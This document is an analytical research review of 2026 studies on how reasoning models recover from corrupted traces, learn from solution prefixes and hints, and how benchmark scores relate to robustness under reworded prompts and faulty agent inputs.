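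GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, and early in training many groups would. If the agent recovers with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. Li and colleagues used groups of 64 attempts, so at a recovery rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 6% of groups would contain a success. The untrained models' average recovery rate was roughly 14%, at which almost every group would contain one, so the groups that fail entirely must come from unusually difficult corruptions.

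Li and colleagues added "repair guidance" to make successes more common. The model is given both the correct and the damaged passage and writes a repair of one to four sentences. Training then makes the model more likely to write this repair when it is given only the damaged passage.

They tested four models on GSM8K with errors written by GPT-5, which was not used in the training. The table shows percent accuracy before and after GASP.

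| Model | Clean problems | Damaged traces, problems solved reliably when clean | Damaged traces, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 58.7 → 70.3 | 12.4 → 95.6 | 9.8 → 78.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 67.9 → 72.4 | 14.3 → 98.6 | 10.2 → 79.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 → 82.9 | 13.8 → 98.2 | 8.9 → 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 → 93.7 | 14.7 → 98.7 | 7.2 → 85.7 |

Training improved recovery by more than 80 points on the problems the models could already solve, while clean accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points. Small models can therefore be trained to recover. Their low recovery before training also had little to do with their benchmark scores, since clean accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 84.9% and recovery only from 12.4% to 14.7%.

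The repair guidance accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, the four models recovered in 34.4 to 44.4% of cases after training. With repairs written by GPT-5, they recovered in 52.7 to 66.9%, far below the results with their own repairs. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to the low probability the models assign to GPT-5's wording. They show mathematically that, other things being equal, the immediate benefit of imitating a repair is proportional to the probability the model already assigns to it.

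The quality of the polluter's errors seems to matter more than whether the polluter adapts to the agent. R1-Qwen-1.5B recovered on 30.8% of all problems when the polluter role received no training. GPT-5 did not adapt to the agent either, but with it as the polluter, R1-Qwen-1.5B recovered on 74.2%, close to the 78.5% from full self-play.

These numbers warrant caution because GPT-5's test errors follow the same pattern as the training errors, a false statement edited into a short stretch of the model's own trace. Li and colleagues do not report a test with passages about another question, the distraction that Li and Goyal used. They also limited answers during training to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If similar limits applied in the tests, some of the clean gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

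The trained models also remained poor at correcting their own mistakes. When asked to revise GSM8K solutions they had got wrong, they fixed 6.1–10.7%, up from 0.2–4.2%. This is surely partly because the model finds these problems difficult, whereas the recovery test uses problems it can solve. Still, a very high recovery rate after GASP does not show that a model will catch its own errors.

### Partial solutions as a source of reward

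Reinforcement learning also produces few correct solutions to hard problems. Three studies from 2026 address this by giving the model the beginning of a correct solution, called a prefix, during training and removing it afterwards.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on its own, but once in 4 when it starts from a suitable prefix. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 0.8% without the prefix and 90% with it. When a group contains both successes and failures, training can make the successful continuations more likely without requiring the model to imitate the prefix.

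Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and human-written or other reference solutions. They selected problems that the model had failed on all 128 tries. For each problem, they tried increasingly long prefixes of the solution and kept the shortest that led to a success. If none did, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. They prompted the model to study the partial solution and complete it. Half of the training problems came with a prefix.

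All results below are for problems without any prefix, in percent. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is generally harder than AIME.

| Training | Hard problems, one try | Hard problems, at least one success in 16 | AIME 2025, one try | HMMT 2025, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
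| The same with prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| The same with prefixes | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

The prefixes clearly helped, but some of these problems could be solved without them. The untrained model had failed each problem 128 times, yet it solved 7.4% of them at least once in 16 new tries, as usually happens when problems are chosen for past failures and then retested. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems also got fairly far without prefixes.

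Prefixes made the biggest difference when the training set also contained many easy problems. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving a model on problems where it already earns rewards, which hinders progress on problems where it earns none. With prefixes, the model earns some reward on the hard problems too.

The model trained on the hard problems in the table, so the two competitions are a better test of general ability. On the competitions, the prefixes added between 0.1 and 6.8 points. Fine-tuning on the same solutions made the model worse than no training, which suggests that a solution can be a useful starting point even when training the model to imitate it is harmful.

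### Carry-over to unaided problems

Practice with a prefix helps the model even when it later works without one, although it never learns to write the prefix. Qu and colleagues think this happens because reasoning models go back over earlier steps. While continuing from a prefix, the model restates parts of it, reconsiders them and starts again from points closer to the beginning, so it learns how to continue from points it might also reach alone.

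They tested this by changing the prompt so that the model had to continue without repeating or mentioning any of the partial solution. The model then solved more problems with prefixes but fewer without them, as the explanation predicts. The change may also have altered other aspects of the reasoning, but the experiment did test the mechanism, whereas the explanation for Li and Goyal's reinforcement learning result is still untested.

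*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took its prefixes from the base model, so it did not need a human or a stronger model to write them. Its method, PrefixRL, samples the base model until it finds one correct trace for each problem, then cuts that trace at three random points between 40 and 80% of its length. The base model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled for reasoning, had failed all 512 tries on each of the 1,000 training problems before it eventually solved them.

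After training with PrefixRL, the Llama model's accuracy on these problems without prefixes was over 45 points higher than with the best alternative, fine-tuning on the correct traces followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B, the advantage was 30 points. PrefixRL also needed about half as much computation, including the computation used to find the traces. On AIME 2025, which was not used in training, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

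In a separate experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained a model only on problems with prefixes, and its accuracy on problems without prefixes still improved. They call this "back-generalization". The improvement was slower when all the prefixes were very long, because the model practised only the last part of each solution, but accuracy had improved somewhat by 800 training steps.

The model did not simply memorize the strategy in the prefix. On one problem, about 90% of its answers at first mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which appeared in many of the prefixes. During training that share fell, and a strategy based on a theorem of Dirichlet became common, up from fewer than 2% of answers. The same shift occurred when the model answered the problem without a prefix. The evidence is a simple keyword count on a single problem, but it is an encouraging sign that a model can use a prefix and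 still reject its approach.

Prefixes written by Qwen3-4B worked about as well for the Llama model as prefixes it wrote itself. The Llama model could therefore learn from another model's partial reasoning despite the unfamiliar writing style, at least over a full training run.

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Off-Context GRPO* that all such methods train for the wrong goal, because they improve the model's answers to prompts that include help, while users will give it prompts without help. Their correction multiplies the credit for each piece of text by the probability that the model would produce it without the help, divided by the probability that it would produce it with the help. A success that depends almost entirely on the help therefore gets very little credit.

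If p is the success rate without help and q is the rate with it, this correction gives successes an average weight of p/q and failures an average weight of (1 − p)/(1 − q). For example, if p is 1% and q is 25%, the average weight is 0.04 for successes and 1.32 for failures.

The drawback of the correction is that, in its idealized form, it returns the average update to exactly what training without help would give, which is close to zero on a problem the model almost never solves. The method still gives a steadier signal, because many small contributions replace one rare large one.

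With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corrected method scored an average of 3.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO across several mathematics benchmarks. This was a relative gain of 13.8%, which implies a rise from about 28% to 32%. With models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, uncorrected training with help did worse than ordinary GRPO, while the corrected version still did better. So what a model learns on problems with help doesn't automatically carry over to problems without it, and may not in small models. Qu et al. and Setlur et al. reported their successes with larger models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

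### Strategy hints

Models can be helped during training with hints that don't come from a solution. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct hints as short as "Pythagorean theorem". A small OpenAI model wrote two hints for each problem, and nobody checked whether they were useful. About half the attempts received no hint, and the rest received one of the two at random. An extra term in the training objective raised the probability of successful answers given the prompt without a hint.

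With 8 attempts per problem, this method, called NudgeRL, averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO averaged 45.4% with 8 attempts, 48.7% with 32 and 45.1% with 64. NudgeRL therefore performed about as well as GRPO with 32 attempts, using only about a third of the computation. Randomly chosen hints worked better than those ranked best, so Lee and colleagues conclude that hints help mainly by making the model try different approaches.

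The main comparison is with ordinary GRPO, so these results do not show that hints are better than solution prefixes. Hints are easier to produce because they don't require a correct solution, but they might help less on problems where the model knows the right approach and can't carry it out.

### Training and the guidability ceiling

These experiments weaken the case for a fixed limit on what models can do with guidance, but most of them measure something slightly different from the guidability test. That test measures whether a model can use help after training, while the prefix studies provide help during training and then test the model without it. The prefix studies show that the set of problems a model can solve is not fixed. This matters because Li and Goyal describe the ceiling in terms of a model's "inherent capability limits".

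Some of the preparatory measurements are more direct evidence about the ceiling, since they show models using help before any special training. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, Agrawal and colleagues found that success rose from 9.1% with no prefix to 79.0% with the whole solution as the prefix, though a prefix that long may contain the answer. Setlur and colleagues plotted success against prefix length for five problems and found that it stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key step, then jumped. A partial trace that stops just before such a step would look useless, so a low guidability score may depend as much on where the trace was cut as on the model.

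Aided performance also changes with training. Setlur and colleagues found that accuracy with prefixes rose during their runs, first near the prefix lengths used in training and then for shorter ones. Qu and colleagues got more successes with prefixes when they instructed the model in the training prompt not to restate the partial solution. In Li and Goyal's reinforcement learning runs, guidability rose, but the benchmark score rose almost as much, so the models may just have become better at mathematics. The finished models did not show a similar gain. On the shared mathematics set, the two models trained from R1-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning scored at most about a point higher than it did.

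Training therefore probably explains part of why models use guidance poorly, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it is for recovery. A convincing experiment would train a model on partial traces, then give it partial traces for new problems it can't solve alone, and compare the results with fresh unaided attempts.

Such an experiment should also include distractions, because training a model to build on whatever it is given could make it easier to mislead. Training it to distrust its own trace, as GASP does, could make it reject good advice. None of these studies reports both tests for a model trained specifically for one of the two skills.

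Training may not remove every limit. Qu and colleagues expect that a model lacks the knowledge needed for certain problems, so even a good partial solution would not be enough for it to solve them.

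## Benchmark scores and stability under reworded or noisy prompts

In some tests, researchers change only the prompt and leave the model's reasoning alone. They reword the question, add typing errors or alter the layout, then check whether the answer changes. The case that benchmark scores predict robustness is much stronger here than for recovery from distractions. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim, arguing that stability follows naturally once models master a task. Its data show a strong link, but mostly between easy tasks and stable answers, which is of limited use for choosing between two models with similar scores.

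### Accuracy and consistent answers

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, in which a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the hardest was GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Each question appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings (none, spaces replaced by another character, or random strings at both ends) and two temperature settings, which control how random the output is.

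Output consistency is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in every configuration, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose a model answers 10 questions in 3 wordings each. It gets 7 questions right every time and gives the same wrong answer to 1 question every time. Its answers to the other 2 questions change with the wording, and 3 of those 6 answers are right. Its accuracy is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and its consistency is 8 out of 10, also 80%.

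An accurate model will be fairly consistent because it is usually right. To allow for this, the researchers calculated a random baseline, which is the chance that a model answers correctly in every configuration if its chance in each one is independent and equal to its average accuracy. In the example, the baseline is 0.8³, or 51%. With 24 configurations, it is 48% for a model with 97% accuracy, 23% for 94%, and 0.5% for 80%.

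Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency (a correlation of 0.96). Consistency was also far above the baseline. On IMDB, the models were 95 to 97% accurate, and their consistency was 81 to 94%, compared with a baseline of 33 to 54%.

Beating this baseline is not very impressive, because it treats all questions as equally hard, whereas some are easy for a given model and others are impossible. A model that always solves the same 80 questions out of 100 and always gives the same wrong answers to the other 20 has a consistency of 100% and a baseline of 0.5%. The comparison therefore shows that a model's errors cluster on particular questions, as one would expect.

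Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that they made only mild changes that kept the prompt's meaning, tested no closed models because of the cost, and did not test tool use or strong adversarial attacks. They also varied the temperature along with the prompt, so some of the inconsistency is randomness that would appear even if the prompt stayed the same.

### Pooled and within-dataset correlations

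The 92.4% figure comes from pooling easy and hard datasets. Pooling can produce a high correlation even if accuracy isn't a useful guide to which model is steadier, as an example with two hypothetical models shows.

| Dataset | Accuracy, model A | Consistency, model A | Accuracy, model B | Consistency, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 80 | 94 | 90 |
| Medium | 75 | 55 | 74 | 65 |
| Hard | 45 | 25 | 44 | 35 |

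Across these six data points, accuracy explains 94% of the variance in consistency. Yet on every dataset, the more accurate model is less consistent by 10 points. Both models are more consistent on easier questions, and this outweighs the difference between them in the overall correlation.

The real data have a similar structure. In the published accuracy table, differences between the six datasets account for about 87% of the variance in accuracy, and differences between models on the same dataset account for 13%. The differences between models matter more to a buyer, who usually has one task and several candidate models.

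The pooled figure does not show how much models with similar accuracy can differ in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was 78% consistent and the smaller one 56%. That 22-point gap is too large to be chance, even with only 100 questions. Llama-4-Scout was less accurate than either, at 88%, but it beat its random baseline by 70.4 points, which puts its consistency at about 75%. The researchers acknowledge such differences but call them modest compared with the overall trend.

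Pooling does not explain everything, however. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 models on four datasets, so the relationship between scores and stability can be checked within each dataset. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, two automatic filters removed those that changed the meaning, and human annotators accepted 92 to 98% of the remaining pairs. The researchers also made each model's output as repeatable as possible so that random sampling would not obscure the effect of wording.

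Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reproduce comparable results for 14 models on two sets of questions about tables from an earlier benchmark, ToRR. ToRR measures robustness differently, by the range of a model's scores on a question across versions of the prompt. The rank correlations below are calculated from the published tables. A correlation must be at least about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level with 13 models, or 0.54 with 14.

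| Dataset | Content | Models | Accuracy range (%) | Rho, accuracy and stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | Facts in tables | 14 | 62–92 | 0.93 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 13 | 63–95 | 0.92 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 13 | 17–76 | 0.89 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 13 | 30–96 | 0.88 |
| FinQA | Financial tables | 14 | 4–47 | 0.38 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 13 | 0–38 | −0.21 |

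On four of the six datasets, the more accurate models were clearly more stable. This supports the claim that benchmark scores predict stability, but there is no comparable evidence that they predict recovery from inserted distractions.

The correlation comes mostly from the wide range of models compared, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1. Among the six models that scored between 93 and 95% on GSM8K, it is only 0.26. Their rates of conflicting answers also differed fairly little, ranging from 15 to 21% of the questions.

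The measure also depends partly on accuracy itself, because a model that is right 95% of the time can fail on some wording of only a limited number of questions. Relative degradation, the share of its score that a model loses, removes part of this effect. On GSM8K, average accuracy over all the wordings was 3 to 6 points lower than on the original wording. Higher-scoring models tended to lose a smaller share of their score, but the rank correlation was about 0.5 and not statistically significant.

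### Consistent wrong answers

Some models did very badly on the two datasets that are exceptions in the table. Llama-3.1-8B solved 4% of the FinQA questions but had the highest robustness score of the 14 models, 63%, because a model that always fails never changes its result. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation on FinQA rises from 0.38 to 0.74. In a newer comparison of the same kind, on SimpleQA, Llama-3.1-8B gave conflicting responses to only 4% of the questions. It was right about 1% of the time and declined to answer nearly everything else.

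Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, with each question in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions of roughly 70 to 85% of the questions. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was +0.79 among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, but −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion.

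Six of the small models averaged 24% accuracy, about what guessing would give with four options, and their scores were almost identical on every benchmark. Each of them most likely chose the same option number for every question, which would make them perfectly consistent despite their low accuracy. The negative figure therefore does not mean that better small models are easier to confuse. These six models form the left arm of a U-shaped curve in which the worst and best models are steady and those in between change their answers most.

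The positive figure also calls for caution. Each point in the analysis is one model on one benchmark, so the analysis again mixes easy and hard tasks, and the larger group contains only eight or nine models. However, the figure is more credible because it agrees with the within-dataset results from Faghih and colleagues.

Consistency is therefore informative only alongside accuracy. For most purposes, a better measure is the share of questions a model gets right in every wording. Faghih and colleagues report that this share generally rises with the ordinary score but always stays below it, and that the gap is widest for models of moderate accuracy.

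### Rankings after one change to the prompt

Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered most models' accuracy but barely changed their ranking, which is what people usually use to compare models. They ranked models on the original and paraphrased versions of six benchmarks. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions.

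Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reached a more worrying conclusion by testing a wider range of changes. They applied 15 perturbations, in four groups, to six multiple-choice benchmarks:

- word-level changes, such as typos, split or merged words, extra spaces and deleted function words
- padding, which puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt
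- added context, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

A language model classified 99.8% of 2,400 prompts with the riskiest word-level changes as still containing everything needed to answer the question. The table gives each model's average accuracy on unaltered prompts without worked examples, followed by the points lost to the most harmful perturbation in each group.

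| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
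| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Clean accuracy is only a rough guide to these losses. Models with higher clean accuracy tended to lose less on average, but the rank correlation was 0.67, just short of the 0.74 needed for statistical significance with eight models. For word-level changes alone, it was 0.33. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B had nearly the same clean accuracy, but padding lowered one model's score by 2 points and the other's by 16.

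The kind of perturbation clearly matters here, whereas Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that different changes acted like interchangeable noise. They looked for changes that lower accuracy on average across nine models, so they could have missed a change that badly affects only one or two. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) supports Romanou and colleagues' finding that the kind of perturbation matters, reporting that a model can be stable under paraphrasing but unstable when the answer options are reordered. If so, a single robustness score would have the same weakness as a single benchmark score.

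### Frequent swaps between close models

Romanou and colleagues report that a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change in the order of the six on one benchmark, so it does not mean that a given pair of models has a 63% chance of trading places. The rank correlations between clean and perturbed scores, averaged over the benchmarks, are mostly high.

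| Perturbation | Rho, no worked examples in the prompt | Rho, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Free paraphrase | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Split words | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Typos | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Deleted function words | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Quotation marks as padding | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Line breaks as padding | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Models can change order often even when correlations are high, because Spearman's rho falls only slightly when neighbours swap places. If two adjacent models out of six swap, rho is still 0.94. If all six swap with a neighbour, in three separate pairs, rho is 0.83. The correlation of 0.82 for typos is therefore compatible with an error in every close comparison.

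Whether two models swap ranks depends on the gap between their scores and on how differently the perturbation affects them. Qwen3-8B led Qwen3-4B by 2.8 points on clean prompts. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B from 78.5% to 62.0% and Qwen3-4B from 75.7% to 68.5%, which put the smaller model 6.5 points ahead. Llama-3.1-8B stayed last on average under every perturbation because it started 21 points behind the next model.

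Averaging over benchmarks makes the models' ranking much more stable. In a separate calculation from the published tables, which ranks the six open-weight models by their average over all six benchmarks, 9 of the 15 perturbations leave the order unchanged. Each of the other six swaps only one pair of neighbouring models, and the two were never more than about 3 points apart on clean prompts. Much of the instability behind the 63% therefore comes from models with similar scores on single benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so repeating the clean test might have produced some of these swaps too.

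Kendall's tau shows the same thing in the paraphrase study. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 means that about 28 of them (5%) are in a different order. Most of those pairs will have nearly equal scores, and these are the models a buyer is likely to be choosing between.

### Losses caused by the scoring

Some apparent fragility comes from the test rather than the model. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to reason step by step before answering multiple-choice science questions. Their scoring program read only the first character of each reply, which was now usually the start of a word such as "Let". Accuracy appeared to fall by 72 to 88%. Searching the same replies for the stated answer recovered almost all of the loss.

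In the same paper, size was a poor guide to prompt stability among ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The correlation between size and the gap from best to worst prompt ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across five datasets, and was not significant on any of them. The least stable model on all five was a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. The scoring may well have been unfair to such a model, because it looked for the answer in the first character of the response.

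The largest losses in *Brittlebench* deserve similar caution. Padding lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.1 to 20.5%, while Llama-3.3-70B fell only from 53.8 to 49.2%. But Faghih and colleagues measured 94.2% for Qwen3-32B on unaltered GSM8K questions, so the *Brittlebench* setup was probably missing many correct answers even before the padding. On the HumanEval programming tasks, word-level changes brought both models below 2% because the models copied the broken words into their programs, which then would not run even when the logic was sound.

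Programs that don't run make it harder to judge whether scores predict robustness, because the model may have misunderstood the damaged prompt or failed to produce an answer in the expected form. For a user, the program has failed whatever the reason.

### Reliability among the best models

Most of the models above are well behind the current best, so newer models may no longer have this problem. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) helps check this. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the variants also change the objects or the layout, so they are not pure rewordings.

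The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Part of this drop is expected even if errors are independent, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

The five models' single-try scores were within about 2 points of each other, but their scores for consistent success ranged from 80.5 to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. A leaderboard based on single tries would have shown them as practically equal. Some of the spread in consistent success may be chance, since 136 families is a small sample and each family accounts for 0.7 points of a score.

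These results fit the weaker version of the claim by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. Models that have nearly mastered a set of tasks are fairly reliable on those tasks. The results fit the stronger version, that very high accuracy is enough to show that a model is ready for dependable use, less well, because scores near 100% differ too little to show which models are more reliable.

Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions themselves and kept only those that at least one of five models from early 2026 had got wrong in four tries, which makes the test somewhat harder than ordinary use. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less informative about text-only work. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

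### From the prompt to the reasoning trace

Prompt studies are relevant to disturbed reasoning if damage to the prompt carries over into the model's reasoning, and there is some evidence that it does. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to rate the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for clean and perturbed prompts. Perturbed prompts lowered the average rating by about 2 points out of 100, and reasoning with higher ratings more often led to the right answer. The effect is small, and GPT-5 had access to the correct answer, which may have influenced the ratings.

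Step-by-step reasoning gave only slight protection against damaged prompts, which suggests that models did little to repair the prompts through reasoning. For the three most harmful word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points without written reasoning and 2.4 points with it. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o on 100 GSM8K problems. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on clean prompts from 42% to 90%, but swapping letters in the prompt lowered it to 70%.

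Still, a model that handles damaged prompts well isn't necessarily good at recovering from distractions inserted into its reasoning. Results from three Qwen3 models that took both kinds of test suggest that the two skills are separate. When Faghih and colleagues reworded GSM8K questions, Qwen3-1.7B gave conflicting answers to 32% of them, compared with 21% for Qwen3-8B and 16% for Qwen3-32B. Yet in Li and Goyal's test with inserted distractions, Qwen3-1.7B recovered more often than either of the larger models. Three related models can't establish a general rule, and the two tests used different mathematics problems. None of these prompt studies inserted text into the models' reasoning, so a larger comparison would need new tests.

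## Agents given faulty inputs or another model's unfinished work

An agent works through a task in many steps, so a fault in its instructions or files can affect everything it does later. Agents that score higher on unaltered tasks usually still do better when their inputs contain faults, but those scores are weak predictors of how much performance an agent will lose. A weaker model often does much better when it continues a stronger model's unfinished work than when it works alone. A stronger model that takes over from a weaker one tends to do worse than it would alone.

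### Errors over many steps

A customer-service agent might read a request, look up the refund policy, check the order with a tool and then issue the refund. Each instruction, file and tool result stays in its context. If the policy is out of date, the agent may issue a refund it should have refused, and every later step starts from an account changed by that mistake.

Even rare errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this to calculate the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, ln 0.5 / ln p. That is about 69 steps for an agent that gets 99% of steps right and about 693 for one that gets 99.9% right. Two models with similar scores on short problems can therefore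 differ greatly on long ones.

Assuming that steps are independent overestimates many models' accuracy. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. They edited the record of earlier turns to vary how many totals were wrong. Models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the record contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem.

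### Faults in four kinds of input

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with faults in four kinds of input: the user's request, the procedures for the task, context from earlier work, and the descriptions of the available tools. For each kind of input, it tested three changes: removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant, and introducing an error. This gave 12 kinds of perturbation.

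| Input | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | No lifetime given for cached data | An earlier, unrelated request | Wrong branch of the code |
| Procedures | Required approval left out | Obsolete review process alongside the current one | "Merge before test" |
| Earlier context | No error report | Discussion of another project | Setting attributed to the wrong module |
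| Tool descriptions | Required argument hidden | Several names for one operation | Tool name spelled differently from the real one |

The tasks came from two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains work across ordinary software applications and grades each task as pass or fail. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each benchmark, once unaltered and once with each of the 12 perturbations, so each model had 300 perturbed runs per benchmark. A language model checked that every altered task kept its goal and still had a solution. If necessary information was missing, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user.

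The table gives clean and perturbed scores, with the relative degradation (the loss as a percentage of the clean score).

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | Perturbed | Degradation (%) | Toolathlon, clean | Perturbed | Degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7 | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4 | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
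| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5 | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1 |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4 |

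Every model did worse with faulty inputs, but models with equal scores on clean inputs lost very different amounts. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on APEX-Agents, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much as Hunyuan-3-High. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 both scored 32.0 on Toolathlon, but Claude Opus 5 lost 11.6% and Kimi K3 lost 28.1%.

How much a model degrades on one benchmark also barely predicts how much it degrades on the other. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two is only 0.05, calculated from the published table. For example, GLM-5.2 lost a smaller share of its score than its predecessor GLM-5.1 on APEX-Agents, but more than twice as much on Toolathlon.

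The most damaging kinds of fault also differed between the benchmarks. For the five models with detailed results on both, faulty procedures and redundant information hurt most on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request stood out as the most damaging.

### Clean scores and the size of the loss

Xu and colleagues compared degradation with a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but did not report how degradation correlated with the clean scores. The correlations below were calculated for this report from their published figures. With ten models, the threshold for significance is again a correlation of about 0.65.

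| Comparison | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score and perturbed score | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Clean score and share of score retained | −0.13 | 0.77 |
| Clean score and points lost | 0.13 | −0.15 |
| Capability index and share of score retained | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The first row shows that the clean score is a reasonable guide to which agent will do best with faulty inputs, and an excellent one on Toolathlon. As with other perturbations, some of this agreement is automatic.

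The second row is closer to the question of robustness, and its results differ between the two benchmarks. The APEX-Agents result depends heavily on two models. Kimi K3 had the lowest clean score and lost the smallest share of it, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score and lost the largest share. Without them, the correlation would be 0.72 instead of −0.13. There is no good reason to exclude them, but a result this sensitive to two models is weak evidence either way.

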